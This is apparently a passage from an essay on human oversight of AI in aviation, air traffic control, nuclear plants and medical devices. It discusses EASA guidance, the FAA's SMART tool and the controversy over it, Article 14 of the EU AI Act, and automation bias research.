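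The requirements for supporting users grow as the AI does more. Designers have to give users explanations they can act on in the time available. When the AI collaborates with a pilot, designers also have to help the two keep a shared picture of the situation, much like the "common ground" that Klein and colleagues called for in 2004.

EASA also expects developers to define the AI's operating domain, show that the training data cover it, and monitor whether the AI has left it. The monitoring requirement addresses the fault that US investigators suspect in Tesla's crashes in fog, but it may be hard to meet with learned models.

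The concept paper is guidance and doesn't bind anyone. EASA published its first formal regulatory proposal on AI in November 2025 and took comments until February 2026. The proposal covers AI that works with a person (Levels 1 and 2) but not AI that works alone (Level 3), for which EASA has no comparable route to approval. EASA planned a second proposal to add the requirements to the rules for specific areas of aviation.

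The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), by contrast, tells engineers in its 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance to avoid personifying AI, partly because doing so blurs who is responsible. Shneiderman's objection to the word "teammate" is similar. The two agencies may still ask for similar evidence, because both want to introduce AI gradually, beginning with uses where a failure would do less harm.

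### Flying airliners with one pilot

Manufacturers have proposed two ways to reduce an airliner's crew. In *extended minimum-crew operations*, two pilots are on board but one rests during the cruise while the other flies alone. In *single-pilot operations*, there is only one pilot for the whole flight.

EASA commissioned a study of both, led by the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre. It concluded in 2025 that, with current cockpits, nobody could sufficiently demonstrate that flying with one pilot at the controls was as safe as flying with two. The difficulties included a pilot falling ill or asleep, having no colleague to cross-check decisions, grogginess after waking, and toilet breaks that leave the controls unattended.

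This finding shows that evidence is missing, not that the proposals are more dangerous. But EASA put the burden of proof on those who wanted to remove a pilot, and compared their proposal with an existing arrangement that has an excellent record. It then turned to "smart cockpit" technology, which could first be used to help two pilots.

The resting pilot is a weak safeguard in a sudden emergency. On Air France 447, the captain came back from his rest and did not identify the stall, which also shows that extra people don't guarantee a correct diagnosis. In the experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, a second crew member did not reduce errors caused by automation bias. The case for a second pilot is strongest when one pilot collapses and the other has to land, because it then depends least on noticing subtle mistakes.

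### The FAA's SMART tool

The FAA both regulates aviation and runs American air traffic control, so it sometimes has to judge whether its own AI is ready. On 21 September 2026 it began using a tool called Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories (SMART) around Washington, D.C. The area includes three major airports, and 67 people died there in a mid-air collision in January 2025.

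SMART helps traffic managers plan by predicting where too many aircraft will need the same airspace. It combines about 200 streams of data, including weather, flight paths and the number of controllers on duty. Staff can use the predictions to consider changing schedules and routes hours or days ahead (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Launches AI-Supported Air Traffic Tool*). For example, if storms are likely to close part of a busy route at five o'clock, an airline might reroute a flight before it leaves the gate.

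*Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)*, a one-page FAA description, calls the system a "planning layer." The system doesn't control aircraft, and the FAA says that controllers remain responsible for keeping them apart.

Several people see a recommendation before it takes effect. *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide* (Ryan, 2026) reports that FAA specialists in Washington analyse the AI's output and send recommendations to the national command centre in Virginia. The command centre passes them to individual facilities, where local managers decide whether to use them.

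This arrangement has strengths under the test applied to military approval, because local managers have the authority to refuse and usually have far more time than a Patriot crew. It is less clear whether they have independent information, since even a manager who knows the local airspace well can't see everything in 200 streams of data. They also need to know where SMART tends to fail, which depends on training and test results.

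On the day the FAA launched its AI tool, Rep. Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat whose district includes Reagan National Airport, objected to using his constituents as "guinea pigs" (*Beyer Calls For Suspension Of AI System Deployed By FAA*, 2026). He said he had been told that air traffic controllers were not consulted on the design or trained before the launch. He wanted the FAA to suspend the tool until feedback from controllers and independently verified stress tests had shown that it was safe.

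Graham (2026) reports in *Transportation works to ease fears about new AI air traffic control tool* that talking with FAA administrator Bryan Bedford eased some of Beyer's worries. But a week later Beyer joined Rep. Ocasio-Cortez (2026) and more than twenty other lawmakers in asking for a pause. In their letter of 9 October, they cite research on automation bias and warn that overworked staff are especially likely to rely on a machine's recommendations.

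The letter's most useful questions are specific. The lawmakers asked

- whether the FAA had completed and signed its usual safety risk assessment,
- how SMART performed in severe weather, with degraded data and during outages,
- whether controllers could override a recommendation after their managers had accepted it, and
- what results would make the trial a success.

The question about overrides matters because the controllers who must keep aircraft safely apart are not the people who approve a recommendation. A controller may discover at five o'clock that a plan approved at noon has sent too many flights into one sector.

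The lawmakers also cited a White House memorandum that treats AI in traffic control systems as "high-impact". By their account, agencies must test such AI before using it, get an independent review of its likely effects, and train operators sufficiently. An agency can decide that a system isn't high-impact, or waive a requirement, but it must explain why in writing. The lawmakers asked for whichever of these documents existed. The dispute is therefore partly about whether the FAA followed existing government rules.

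Most of the Democrats on the House transportation committee then asked the Government Accountability Office to investigate. They worried that SMART might interfere with controllers' decisions or "hallucinate safety-critical information" (Wilkinson, 2026, *House Democrats push FAA to pause AI tool deployed in DC airspace*). Generative AI is known to hallucinate, but the FAA's one-page description doesn't specify what kinds of model SMART uses. A forecasting model that doesn't generate text could still badly underestimate traffic.

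Officials mostly answered that humans would stay in charge. "It's always going to be a human that manages the airspace," Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy said at the launch. Bedford argued to Reuters that better tools lead to better decisions and called SMART "transformational" (The Jerusalem Post, *FAA asked to pause use of Washington-area flight management AI tool*). He also complains, reasonably, that under the system SMART is meant to improve, no FAA facility has a unified view of the whole national airspace (OPB, *The FAA wants to reboot the nation's airspace*, 2026).

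On 10 November the FAA extended SMART to all 22 centres that manage high-altitude traffic across the country. The lawmakers had understood that a 90-day evaluation would come first, ending about 20 December, but the expansion came on day 50.

The FAA reported that SMART had helped to reroute 180 flights since September, saving each an average of ten minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel. The total is about 30 hours and 14,000 gallons, a real but small benefit from seven weeks of use. These figures measure efficiency and provide almost no evidence about safety. Even if none of the 180 changes caused a problem, the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of about one problem in every 60 changes.

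The public knows little about how the FAA tested SMART. The agency's November announcement didn't address the lawmakers' questions about testing and training. *Lawmakers Question FAA's Nationwide AI Rollout* (Ryan, 2026) reports that 24 House Democrats wrote on 24 November that they had still received no "substantive information" proving proper validation. They also raised reports that the agency may have retaliated against employees who questioned the pace, and asked for a reply by 30 November.

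In their letter, they mentioned a nationwide halt to departures on 13 November, three days after the expansion. The FAA blamed a telecommunications failure and ruled out SMART as the cause, saying that the tool doesn't feed information directly into the air traffic control system. The timing alone is no reason to doubt the FAA's explanation.

The critics have shown that the evidence is not public, but not that SMART is unsafe. The November letter's signatories were all Democrats questioning a Republican administration, though their questions would be sensible whoever asked them. The FAA's best argument is that a bad forecast will usually cause delays, and that controllers can still prevent a bad plan from leading to a collision. That argument is weaker when SMART fails to predict congestion, because there is no recommendation to review and controllers may face more aircraft than they expected.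 A test for such failures would compare SMART's forecasts with the traffic that followed, especially on days when the weather changed suddenly.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires developers to design "high-risk" AI so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret, disregard or reverse its output, and stop the system safely. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on the AI.

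A separate article requires organisations that use high-risk AI to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. When AI identifies people remotely from their faces or other physical features, Article 14 generally requires two people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it.

These duties were due to apply to most high-risk AI from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay because the technical standards that companies would use to comply were late. The EU's Council and Parliament then backed fixed dates under which Article 14 doesn't yet apply to anyone. The duties would start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, such as some AI in critical infrastructure, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices.

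Article 14 also covers less safety-critical work than its wording suggests. The Act excludes AI used only for military purposes, and Article 14 doesn't apply directly to aircraft and cars, which have their own EU safety laws. The Commission has to take the Act's requirements into account when it writes new rules under those laws, which is one reason EASA's proposal matters.

The article doesn't define "effective". It sets no share of errors that an overseer must catch and no minimum time for a decision, and it doesn't mention access to information from outside the AI. Suppose a hospital's AI misses one tumour in 20 and the radiologist who oversees it finds a tenth of the missed tumours. It is unclear whether this counts as effective oversight, even if the radiologist understands the system, knows about automation bias and has full authority to overrule it.

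Awareness of automation bias is a particularly weak standard. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick trained people about this bias, but the training did not help them notice what the computer failed to report.

The wording is general because the same article has to cover both software that screens job applicants and software that helps run a power grid. Under the Act, oversight should be in proportion to the risk, the AI's autonomy and the setting, and a single required detection rate would make little sense for both uses. Technical standards could supply more exact tests for each use, but until they do, a developer can more easily show that a stop button exists than that anyone would press it in time. Green criticised oversight policies in general for this weakness.

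### Nuclear plants

Nuclear regulators have long expected operators and equipment to be tested together. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission reviews control room designs using a guide called NUREG-0711, and expects applicants to put real operating crews in a realistic simulator to see whether crew and equipment together perform safely, both in normal operation and in emergencies. An AI that changed how a crew ran the reactor would probably need this kind of test.

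The NRC's 2023 AI strategic plan describes four levels of AI use: AI that gives people insights, AI that works with them, AI that operates under their supervision, and AI that decides without them. The plan used these levels to prepare the agency for future applications and did not approve any.

In practice, nuclear plants have started by using AI for tasks that don't involve controlling the reactor. In 2024, the Diablo Canyon plant in California introduced a generative AI tool that helps staff search technical documents. The tool can't move a control rod, but a wrong answer could still mislead a technician, as in Pan and colleagues' hypothetical example of an outdated procedure.

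No NRC rule explicitly bans AI from controlling a reactor, but safety systems, such as those that shut a reactor down, must meet evidence requirements that are difficult for a learned model. Engineers have to specify what the software must do and verify that it does it. In a 2024 joint paper, the American, British and Canadian nuclear regulators advised developers to consider both how much autonomy an AI has and how serious its failure would be. A model that recommends when to inspect a pump could therefore be acceptable long before one that decides when to open a valve.

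### Medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has authorised more than a thousand medical devices that use AI, most of them in radiology. The FDA's questions about the doctor depend on what the device does.

Federal rules require companies whose software marks suspicious areas on scans to show through testing that it helps people read the scans better. Companies usually do this by having radiologists read the same scans with and without the AI. Software that only moves urgent scans up the queue is exempt from this requirement, and its maker can usually test the software alone. Those tests can't show whether radiologists become less careful with scans that the AI didn't flag.

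Even the stricter requirement has gaps. It compares doctors who use the AI with doctors working alone, so a device can pass even if the AI alone would have done better. Doctors can also improve on average while doing worse on the cases the AI gets wrong. In Taib's experiment, the experienced British readers found far fewer of the cancers the AI missed when they used it than when they didn't. A device with that weakness could still raise the overall detection rate if it rarely missed a cancer.

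The FDA also allows some AI to work without a doctor's check. In 2018 it authorised IDx-DR, which looks for diabetic eye disease and gives a result that no clinician has to interpret. Because no specialist would be there to catch mistakes, the company had to show how the AI performed by itself in the kind of clinic that would use it. In a test on 900 patients at ten primary care sites, it detected about 87 percent of those with more than mild disease and correctly cleared about 90 percent of the others. Some AI that doctors supervise reaches the market with less evidence from real clinics.

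The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 is the clearest case of a law that relies on human review. Under the Act, some software that advises health professionals is not regulated as a medical device. To qualify, the software must not analyse medical images, and it must let professionals review the basis of each recommendation for themselves, so that they don't rely primarily on the recommendation. If the software meets these and other conditions, its maker needs no FDA authorisation and doesn't have to show that anyone carries out the review.

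The reasoning is that a professional who can see why the software recommends a drug can judge the recommendation, much as they would judge a textbook. However, in its 2022 guidance, the FDA cited automation bias and treated software for urgent decisions as a medical device, because a doctor in a hurry may not have time to review the recommendation independently. The agency issued a more permissive version in January 2026.

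Even without time pressure, reading a language model's reasoning may not help people catch its errors. In a study by Spitzer and colleagues, access to GPT-4's reasoning did not make radiologists less likely to follow its wrong diagnoses.

### Asking for proof of the human check

Some regulators ask whether people can perform the role a design gives them. The NRC expects crews to show in a simulator that they can, and EASA declined to assume that one pilot could do the work of two. UN Regulation 157 instead requires a car to stop itself if its driver doesn't respond. Article 14 of the EU AI Act and the Cures Act exemption mainly require that a person be *able* to check the AI. The FAA's public defence of SMART also rests on people reviewing its recommendations, but there is no published figure for how many bad ones they stop.

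Regulators have practical reasons for stopping there. Proving that people catch rare errors is expensive, and a demanding test could delay a useful tool. If a mistake would only make a flight late, a light test may be enough. But the cost is easy to overstate, because an agency can plant errors instead of waiting for real ones. The FAA could give SMART's reviewers 60 flawed recommendations in a simulation, mixed with several hundred sound ones. If they stopped all 60, the rule of three would put their miss rate below about 5 percent for errors of that kind. If they stopped only 20, the FAA would know that its human check was weak before a real error occurred.
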